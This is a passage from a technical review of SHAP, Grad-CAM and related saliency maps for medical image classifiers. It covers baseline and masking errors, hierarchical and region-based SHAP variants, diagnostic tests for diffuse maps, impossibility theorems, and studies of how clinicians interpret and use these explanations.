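The rows with 50 images use expected gradients, and the others use integrated gradients. On chest X-rays, replacing the black baseline with real images made no difference, even when all of those images were normal. Another patient's ribs and heart are in slightly different places, so subtracting that patient's image leaves differences all over the chest. The generated version avoids this, but 85 percent of the attribution still fell outside the outlines. Most of the spread on X-rays must therefore have another cause, such as noisy gradients or a network that uses other parts of the image.

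A generated baseline can also make a map too compact. Any pixel that the generator leaves unchanged gets zero attribution, whether or not the classifier uses it. If a classifier relies on a scanner mark and the generator removes only the lesion, the mark disappears from the map. The class score of the generated image helps detect this problem, because it stays high if the generator has left the decisive evidence in place.

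### Masked images unlike the training images

Most classifiers are not trained on partly blacked-out scans, so black patches may change their output for reasons unrelated to the tissue underneath. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour on a brain MRI slice. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The model's predictions generally shifted towards "healthy" on masked images, an effect they call missingness bias.

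Such a shift can give positive SHAP values to an entire image. Suppose a lesion fills two of 196 patches and adds 6 to the class score. The content of the other patches doesn't affect the score, but blacking out any patch lowers it by 0.05. Every patch therefore gets a SHAP value of at least 0.05. The 194 healthy patches receive 9.7 in total and the lesion receives 6.1, or 39 percent of the sum. The map is positive everywhere and looks the same in every run.

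Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs rather than retrain the network. Their method, MCal, takes the class scores $z$ for a masked image and replaces them with

$$R(z)=Wz+b.$$

It fits $W$ and $b$ so that predictions for randomly masked images match the network's predictions for the complete images as closely as possible. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of hidden patches, because adding the same $b$ to every output would leave the SHAP values of the class score unchanged. In the example, the correction would have to add 0.05 for each hidden patch.

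After the correction, the patches that SHAP ranked highest on brain MRI preserved more of the network's confidence when shown alone. But MCal's target is the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, so the corrected classifier may learn to predict a tumour that isn't visible. Also, the resulting map explains the corrected classifier, which can differ from the one the hospital uses. Retraining with masked images has the same drawback and requires access to the network's weights. Filling the gaps with realistic tissue doesn't change the classifier, but it may introduce new features.

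### Larger players

Sampling error disappears when there are few enough players for a program to evaluate every possible mask. Dividing the lungs into 12 anatomical zones, for example, gives only 4,096 masks. Superpixels are usually too numerous for this, but sampling error still matters less with them than with pixels. Using zones or superpixels doesn't correct a bad baseline or the network's reaction to masked images.

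Coarse regions can also hide what the classifier used. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that coarse groups made their search for important regions in photographs more stable, but merged parts of objects with background and redundant areas. One of their methods therefore starts with coarse groups, then searches the smaller regions inside them. Two SHAP methods also start with coarse regions and move to finer ones.

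#### Hierarchical Shapley values

Teneggi and colleagues designed h-Shap, which they tested on the malaria smears described earlier, for images that are positive if at least one part is positive. A region without a positive part then has a Shapley value of zero, and so does everything inside it, so the program can discard low-scoring quadrants without examining them further. The threshold for keeping a quadrant is either zero or a percentile of the values at the same level. While the program divides one quadrant, everything outside it stays hidden. The baseline is the average training image. The pixels that remain at the end receive equal scores that sum to 1.

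Five rounds can narrow an image to one of 1,024 pieces. If only one piece is positive, this takes at most 80 runs of the classifier (16 per round), whereas the ordinary formula would need $2^{1024}$ runs. Under the assumption, and with a minimum size of one pixel, the result equals the exact SHAP map.

In the medical experiment, a ResNet-18 checked 240 test smears for trophozoites, a growing stage of the malaria parasite, and classified more than 99 percent correctly. h-Shap was 10 to 100 times faster than the other SHAP methods. Grad-CAM was faster still but less accurate. The accuracy score somewhat favoured h-Shap because it counted every pixel with a value above one millionth as highlighted, so a tiny error in a pixel-level map counted as much as a strong false highlight.

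The assumption can fail even for a single cell. Suppose an infected cell lies at the exact centre of the smear, and the classifier can detect it only when the whole cell is visible. In the first round, each quadrant gets a quarter of the credit. In the second, the program examines one quadrant at a time. No quadrant contains the whole cell, so every value is zero and the final map is blank. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results.

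Shifting the grid wouldn't help a classifier that needs evidence from places far apart, such as the earlier one that has to find 20 bleeds in the retina. If 40 bleeds are spread evenly, each quadrant contains only ten. The map is again blank after the first round, although the exact SHAP map would mark all 40.

#### ShapBPT

ShapBPT replaces the fixed rectangles of SHAP's partition method with regions that follow the image. Rashid and colleagues start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ with the smallest value of

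$$d(T_i,T_j)=(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region, and the squared colour range is a sum over the colour channels. Areas of similar colour and simple shape therefore merge early. The program then works back down the resulting tree, always splitting the region with the largest total attribution. A good tree isolates an object after a few splits, while rectangles may need many to follow its outline.

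In tests on photographs and other non-medical images, ShapBPT usually overlapped the outlined objects better than SHAP's rectangles did, and also did better on insertion and deletion. Twenty people ranked four explanations of photographs by how helpful they were. ShapBPT came first in 51 percent of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33 percent, LIME in 10 percent and SHAP's rectangles in 6 percent. These results may not carry over to X-rays, where organs overlap and a hazy lesion can fade into normal lung.

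#### Compact shapes created by grouping

With ShapBPT, as with the ordinary partition method, the shape of a highlight can come from how the pixels are grouped rather than from the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises a breast tumour by a few specks of calcium at the edge of a 1,000-pixel mass. If the program stops before splitting the mass, it colours all 1,000 pixels equally. The map then matches a radiologist's outline and probably overlaps well with a smooth Grad-CAM highlight, but it greatly exaggerates the area the classifier used.

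When Rashid and colleagues explained a Swin Transformer, ShapBPT's maps were clear and focused, while the other methods put much of their attribution on the background. Grouping pixels may have removed noise, but it could also have hidden real evidence in the background. A focused map alone doesn't make noise removal more plausible, but ShapBPT's better insertion and deletion results do.

*SegX* (Zhang, Zhu and Luo, 2025) trains a second network to outline the diseased area and deletes everything in the SHAP or Grad-CAM map outside that outline. For a ResNet, this raised the IoU of the SHAP maps from 0.125 to 0.136 on skin lesions and from 0.076 to 0.084 on chest X-rays. Some improvement is almost guaranteed if the outlines are good, because the method removes false highlights without running the classifier again. It would also remove a highlight on a scanner mark that the classifier used.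 Zhang, Zhu and Luo recognise this danger and propose a separate warning score based on the overlap between the original map and the outline.

### Tests that separate errors from distributed evidence

A sequence of tests can narrow down the cause of a diffuse map, which may be the calculation or the classifier, but no single test can distinguish the two. The table lists the results expected if one cause dominates.

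| Test | Random error | Baseline or masking error | Evidence spread over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Scattered values move | Map stays similar | Map stays similar |
| More samples | Scattered values shrink | Map stays similar | Map stays similar |
| Another baseline | Scattered values remain | Map changes markedly | Main pattern usually remains |
| Coarser players | Weight gathers in a few regions | Weight usually stays spread out | Weight stays spread out |
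| Randomised network weights | Scattered values change | Some patterns may remain | Pattern disappears |
| Realistic replacement of the marked background | Output hardly changes | Output hardly changes | Output falls, unless other evidence suffices |

The user should repeat the calculation with a new random seed but the same image, baseline and settings. In the noise example, two pixel maps made this way would have a correlation of about 0.01, or 0.78 after adding up the pixels in each patch. DeepSHAP always gives the same map for fixed baseline images, so the user has to draw new baseline images instead. With KernelSHAP, the user should also switch off the default limit of ten non-zero players.

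If using four times as many samples halves the scattered values, they are probably random error. The total absolute weight is a convenient check. In the noise example, it would fall from about 403 to 204, while the signed values would still add up to roughly 6. If the total stays far above the rise in the score as samples are added, this suggests that real positive and negative effects cancel out or that the error is systematic.

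The user can recompute the map with another baseline, such as a blurred image, an average colour or images of healthy patients. A change in the map does not prove that the first baseline was wrong. But if the background gets high attributions only when hidden regions are filled with black, the network is probably reacting to the black patches. The user can check this by covering everything except the lesion, first with black and then with realistic tissue, and comparing the network's outputs.

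Summing the pixel SHAP values within each patch is quick, but recalculating SHAP with patches as the players is better because it also reduces the sampling problem. Shifting the patches by half their width shows whether the result depends on where their borders fall. If the attribution is still spread over many patches after the earlier tests, the model is more likely to be using evidence distributed across the image.

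If a map stays the same after the network's weights are randomised, it reflects the image, the baseline or the grouping rather than anything the network learned. ShapBPT's region outlines will partly remain because they come from the image, so the comparison should concentrate on the values. A change in the map is only weak evidence that it reflected what the network learned, because random errors also change between runs. In Young and colleagues' skin lesion study, KernelSHAP maps changed somewhat even when the network stayed the same.

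**Removal of the marked region.** A diffuse map can be tested by removing the highlighted background and leaving the lesion in place. If the map is accurate, the output should drop more than it does when random areas of the same size are removed, and this should hold for more than one choice of replacement pixels. In *AttributionLab*, the rank correlation between methods' insertion scores and their true accuracy was 0.42 when unfamiliar colours did not affect the network's output and 0.02 when they did. Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem on medical images. They deleted all attribution outside the experts' outlines, but removing pixels in the order given by these corrected maps did not reduce confidence as rapidly as they expected. They could not tell whether the networks used other parts of the images or reacted to the replacement pixels.

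Redundant evidence complicates the removal test, because the output may stay high if any remaining part of the disease is enough for the prediction. A reverse test can help. It keeps only the highlighted background and replaces everything else, including the lesion, with realistic healthy tissue. If the classifier still predicts the disease from the highlighted areas, but not from random areas of the same size, the scattered highlights contain real evidence.

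## What a matching or diffuse map tells a clinician

Distinguishing calculation errors from distributed evidence requires running the classifier again on altered images. A doctor reading a scan usually has neither the time nor the software for this, and sees only a prediction with one or two maps. The doctor can be wrong to treat a SHAP map that matches Grad-CAM as confirmation of the prediction, or a diffuse one as a warning.

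### Agreement between methods as evidence

Several papers treat agreement between explanation methods as support for the model. *GastroViT* (2025), which classifies endoscopy images, reports that Grad-CAM and SHAP highlight the same area, which it calls crucial for the classification. *Cross-Attention Multimodal Fusion for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) takes overlap between LIME and Grad-CAM on mammograms as proof of the model's "internal consistency". *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (2026) argues that clinicians are more confident when Grad-CAM++ maps agree with SHAP values for patient data, such as age and tumour stage.

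Using a second map to confirm the first is like using a second medical test. Suppose each method has a 20 percent chance of marking a region that the classifier ignores. If the errors are independent, both methods will mark the region only 4 percent of the time. If every such error has a cause that affects both methods, the figure stays at 20 percent and the second map adds no evidence.

SHAP and Grad-CAM share some causes of error but not others. Sampling noise affects KernelSHAP but not Grad-CAM, and it would rarely produce a compact region in the same place as Grad-CAM's, so noise is unlikely to explain a match. But both methods explain the same classifier on the same image, and under the conditions for exact equality, their positive regions must match mathematically, whatever the network has learned.

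A match also can't show that the marked area contains the disease. The red circles in *GastroViT*'s figures aren't evidence of this, because they mark the area that SHAP and Grad-CAM highlighted. In the cancer study, SHAP explains the patient data and Grad-CAM++ explains the image, so neither can be used to check the other.

A shortcut in the classifier is a more serious problem, because two accurate maps will both highlight it. This helps if the shortcut is a scanner mark in the corner, which a doctor will recognise as irrelevant, but it is dangerous if the shortcut lies next to the disease. Suppose a classifier detects a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Both maps then highlight the correct side of the chest and look convincing, but the classifier will miss patients who have no drain yet and most need the diagnosis. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical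 imaging* (2026), a systematic review, warns that explanation maps may highlight regions that correlate with the labels but are not evidence of disease.

Grad-CAM is also an imperfect reference for judging SHAP. By 2022, researchers had compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. It also located tubes, pacemakers and other devices poorly, even though the network recognised them very well. These results don't show whether Grad-CAM misplaced the evidence or the network used something other than the device. The gap remained in the 2026 results of Chapagai and colleagues.

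Expert outlines vary too. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, asked seven radiologists to outline the abnormal areas on five MRI images of patients with a muscle disease. For one image, the share of the network's saliency map inside the outline ranged from 0 to 0.84, depending on which radiologist drew it. A study with one expert per image would have reported only one of these values.

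### The endoscope-inset experiment

Asare and colleagues tested whether the weight a map puts on a suspected shortcut reflects how much the classifier depends on it. Many endoscopy images in their collection contain a green inset from ScopeGuide, a system that shows the endoscope's position inside the body. The inset appears in 96.6 percent of images of a healthy caecum (the start of the large bowel) and in none of the images from the oesophagus or stomach. A network could therefore use the inset to tell the lower digestive tract from the upper without using any features of the tissue.

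The researchers blacked out the inset in all 149 test images that contained it and compared the predictions before and after. For 40 of these images, they also measured how much of each map's weight fell on the inset, which covered 18.3 percent of the image on average. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the inset's share of the map's weight equals its share of the image's area.

| Network | SHAP ratio | Grad-CAM ratio | Accuracy with inset | Accuracy with inset hidden | p-value |
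|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 1.19 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 93.3% | 89.3% | 0.15 |
| MobileViT-S | Not reported | Not reported | 96.6% | 87.2% | below 0.001 |

For ResNet-50, SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME all assigned the inset more importance than its size would suggest, with a ratio of 1.32 for LIME. Yet hiding the inset made only four correct answers wrong and two wrong answers right. For the vision transformer, SHAP and Grad-CAM assigned the inset less importance than its size would suggest, but hiding it made nine correct answers wrong and three wrong answers right.

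Neither change is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the vision transformer depended on the inset more than ResNet-50 did. Only MobileViT-S, a small transformer for devices with limited computing power, clearly depended on the inset, losing 14 correct answers and gaining none when it was removed. Its lead over ResNet-50 also shrank from 1.75 percentage points on the original test images to 0.25 points on images from another collection. But Asare and colleagues don't report attribution shares for MobileViT-S, which would have been the most informative. The experiment does show that three methods can agree on a suspicious region even when removing it makes no measurable difference to accuracy.

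Redundant evidence could explain the ResNet-50 result. If the model can identify the caecum from either the inset or the bowel lining alone, SHAP splits the credit equally between them, but hiding the inset does not change the prediction.

Accuracy also depends on how close a prediction was to changing, which an attribution share doesn't measure. Suppose SHAP explains the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, and the contributions of the regions simply add up:

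| | Positive contributions | Negative contributions | Lead | Inset's contribution | Inset's share of positive weight | Lead without inset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Image B | 10 | −9 | 1 | 1.5 | 15% | −0.5 |

The inset has a larger share of the weight in image A, but hiding it changes the prediction only in image B. For an inset that covers 18.3 percent of the image, these shares correspond to ratios of 1.37 in image A and 0.82 in image B, close to the SHAP ratios for the two networks.

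Noise also makes the comparison less clear, because random values spread evenly over an image put about 18.3 percent of their weight on the inset, which pulls the ratio towards 1 whatever the network does. The black rectangle might also have caused errors, as masked patches can. This seems less likely here, because both networks recognised nearly all the polyps in the collection with expert outlines, where the inset was already black.

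### What the impossibility theorems imply for SHAP

The inset results come from a few networks, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general limit on what users can infer from attribution values in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorems apply to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

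A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be the brightness of a mark on an X-ray. It is 0.6 in the patient's image and 0 in the black baseline. The SHAP value is $f(0.6)-f(0)$, so it depends on only two points of the function. The following three models have the same SHAP value:

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(0.6)$ | $f(0.7)$ | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises with brightness near 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
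| Output is constant near 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output falls with brightness near 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A doctor cannot infer from a SHAP value whether a slightly brighter mark would raise the predicted risk. The mark has a SHAP value of 1 in all three models, but making it slightly brighter raises the risk in one, leaves it unchanged in another, and lowers it in the third. The same is true of a SHAP value of zero, because the predicted risk can return to its baseline at a brightness of 0.6 and still be changing steeply there.

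Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any behaviour near the patient's image and any attribution value. They need two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range of interest, as a black baseline usually does, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks are. For any rule that uses only the attributions to decide whether a model is sensitive to the mark,

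$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate on any sensitive model, and specificity is its lowest success rate on any insensitive model. If the rule's sensitivity is at least 80 percent, its specificity is at most 20 percent, so there is an insensitive model for which it raises a false alarm at least 80 percent of the time. Guessing "sensitive" at random 80 percent of the time gives the same guarantee. The result also holds for groups of features, so using patches instead of pixels doesn't avoid the problem.

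The guarantee covers the worst case, and SHAP might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three collections of small non-medical images. They then used SHAP values to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. The predictions were close to random, but on images, plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better. Changing a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range hardly affects most networks, so this is a hard test, and its results are weak evidence about lesions or large patches.

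The theorems also don't rule out that SHAP can be informative about restricted models. For a linear model, the attributions recover the behaviour exactly. But for a slightly more complicated family, simple curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for the effect of a small change at least a quarter of the time. The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM because ReLU breaks completeness, but this doesn't make Grad-CAM more reliable.

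A user with a precise question can still answer it by running the model. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when a pixel changes by up to $\delta$, and the output can change at a rate of at most $L$. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with no false alarms that uses $n$ runs and detects the effect with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

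With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs have a 92 percent chance of detecting the effect. For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs. If the user tests only what happens when the whole mark disappears, as Asare and colleagues did with the inset, each image needs just one extra run for each choice of replacement.

### Faithful maps that a doctor can't use

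A diffuse map may pass every faithfulness test and still be of little use in diagnosis. Innani and colleagues, in their review of AI for tissue slides, distinguish causal validity, which corresponds to faithfulness, from causability, which means that the explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding of the case. They argue that clinical trust requires both. A highlight on the edge of a slide, for example, could be causally valid without helping the pathologist understand the case.

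If SHAP and Grad-CAM both highlight a spot in the upper right lung, a radiologist can examine that spot and agree or disagree. A diffuse SHAP map that covers both lungs, the ribs and part of the background gives the radiologist no particular finding to check, even if every value is correct.

Doctors also work with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain what they see. Haze across both lungs might be pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, and a map that covers the haze doesn't help a doctor choose between them. SHAP can help somewhat more if the software explains both diagnoses. By the linearity axiom, subtracting the map for heart failure from the map for pneumonia gives the SHAP map for the difference between the two class scores. The result shows which regions favour one diagnosis over the other, but not which sign the classifier recognised. Compact maps have the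 same limitation, as with the misclassified mole in the study by Young and colleagues.

The display threshold adds another difficulty. Suppose a diffuse map has 100 patches with values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, while a compact map has ten patches with values between 9.5 and 10 and zero elsewhere.

| Threshold, as a share of the maximum | Patches shown, diffuse map | Patches shown, compact map |
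|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 10 |
| 80% | 30 | 10 |
| 90% | 15 | 10 |

Raising the threshold on the diffuse map makes the explanation look focused, but the 15 remaining patches hold only about a fifth of the total weight.

Broad maps can lead radiologists to distrust even an accurate model. In the muscle disease study, the network classified 94.8 percent of images correctly, and seven radiologists reviewed five of its saliency maps. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas, and some called them "very broad and generic". Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. These maps came from the network's attention mechanism, not SHAP.

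Doctors couldn't use the maps, and Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also found little sign that the maps were faithful. On the muscle images, blurring the most important pixels first had almost the same effect on the output as blurring the least important first, with an average difference of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The SHAP versions, which the radiologists didn't see, were no better. On breast ultrasound images, replacing the attention map with SHAP lowered the share of weight inside the lesion from 0.114 to 0.041 and the blurring score from 0.081 to 0.005. Results on SHAP's faithfulness are mixed elsewhere. Costa da Silva found it the most faithful method on lymph node tissue, but it had the lowest score in the SAP-ViT comparison. A doctor therefore can't assume that a diffuse SHAP map accurately reflects a complicated decision.

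A compact map is easier to use, but it may hide evidence that the classifier relied on. In the Stanford comparison, Grad-CAM often marked one large area when an abnormality appeared in several separate places. In the earlier example of a retina with 40 small bleeds, a compact map might show only the strongest spot. A doctor who recognises that spot as dust on the lens might reject a correct prediction, while one who confirms that it is a bleed might accept a prediction of severe disease even though a single bleed is far too little evidence for it.

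Software could keep the map both compact and accurate by showing the strongest regions along with the share of the total positive attribution they contain. If that share were 20 percent, the doctor would know that most of the evidence, or most of the noise, lay elsewhere in the image.

Some experts question whether doctors need such explanations at all. Innani and colleagues describe a consensus process in which 37 experts rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based cancer tests, but explainability only as recommended. On that view, a classifier that has performed well in clinical trials is acceptable even if nobody can explain its individual predictions. Innani and colleagues themselves take a middle position and regard explanations as most valuable in early adoption, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review.

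### How doctors judge and use the maps

Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, asked doctors and other medical professionals to compare Grad-CAM with SHAP. Their 54 respondents came from eight countries and looked at ten endoscopy images, each with a network's prediction and both maps. The network was right on eight images and confidently wrong on two. When asked which explanation would be useful in practice, the respondents answered as follows:

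| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30 |
| Both together | 14 |
| Either one | 4 |
| SHAP | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |

Respondents described Grad-CAM as "intuitive" and "user friendly". They called the SHAP maps "confusing" and "hard to interpret", and one complained of not knowing where to look because several spots were green. Another suggested using red for disease and green for healthy tissue, but this misunderstood the colours, which showed whether a region supported or opposed the network's prediction. A few preferred SHAP because they found it more specific or more closely connected to the data.

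The respondents' preference for Grad-CAM doesn't show that it explained the network better. Several liked it because the red area covered the polyp, which is a judgement about location. The maps also had different colour schemes, and Grad-CAM used smooth highlights while SHAP used blocks of pixels, so a better display might have changed some answers. Hicks and colleagues suspect that the reasons were partly superficial and recommend training doctors to read the maps. Respondents also agreed poorly on individual questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.049 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The survey didn't measure whether either map improved diagnosis. Asare and colleagues have prepared a blinded rating of SHAP, Grad-CAM and two other methods by clinicians but have no results yet.

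Heat maps do better in questionnaires than in studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate them favourably. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5 percent of cases on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a saliency map, so the map added only 0.8 percentage points. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of an explanation, 31 percent changed for the worse.

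*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and with Grad-CAM their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the images without the heat maps first, so familiarity with the images could account for some of the improvement in both accuracy and speed.

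An explanation that makes doctors trust an AI system more helps when the system is right and may harm when it is wrong. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, describe an experiment with 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some received local explanations, which concern the individual image, and others received global ones, which concern how the system decides in general. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published the average accuracies:

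| AI advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

With local explanations, physicians' accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher when the AI's advice was correct and 2.5 points lower when it was incorrect. If these estimates are accurate, local explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. However, physicians who saw them also tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. Accuracy was low when the advice was incorrect, so neither type of explanation reliably exposed the AI's errors.

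Saliency maps can sometimes help doctors resist bad advice from AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment with manipulated cases. Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate of automation bias, or uncritical acceptance of the AI's answer, fell from 41.7 to 20.0 percent when they saw saliency maps. Across all readers, about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision, and among the most experienced, about one in six did.

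The opposite error is to reject a correct prediction because its map looks wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students and found that explanations containing a lot of incorrect information harmed their performance when the AI was correct. In a breast ultrasound case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the AI correctly classified a lesion as malignant after eight radiologists had judged it benign. Seven thought the heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. The researchers selected this single case as an example of error, and the radiologists might have rejected the prediction even without a map. But a diffuse SHAP map could easily have the same effect, even if the prediction was sound and the scattered values came only from the calculation.
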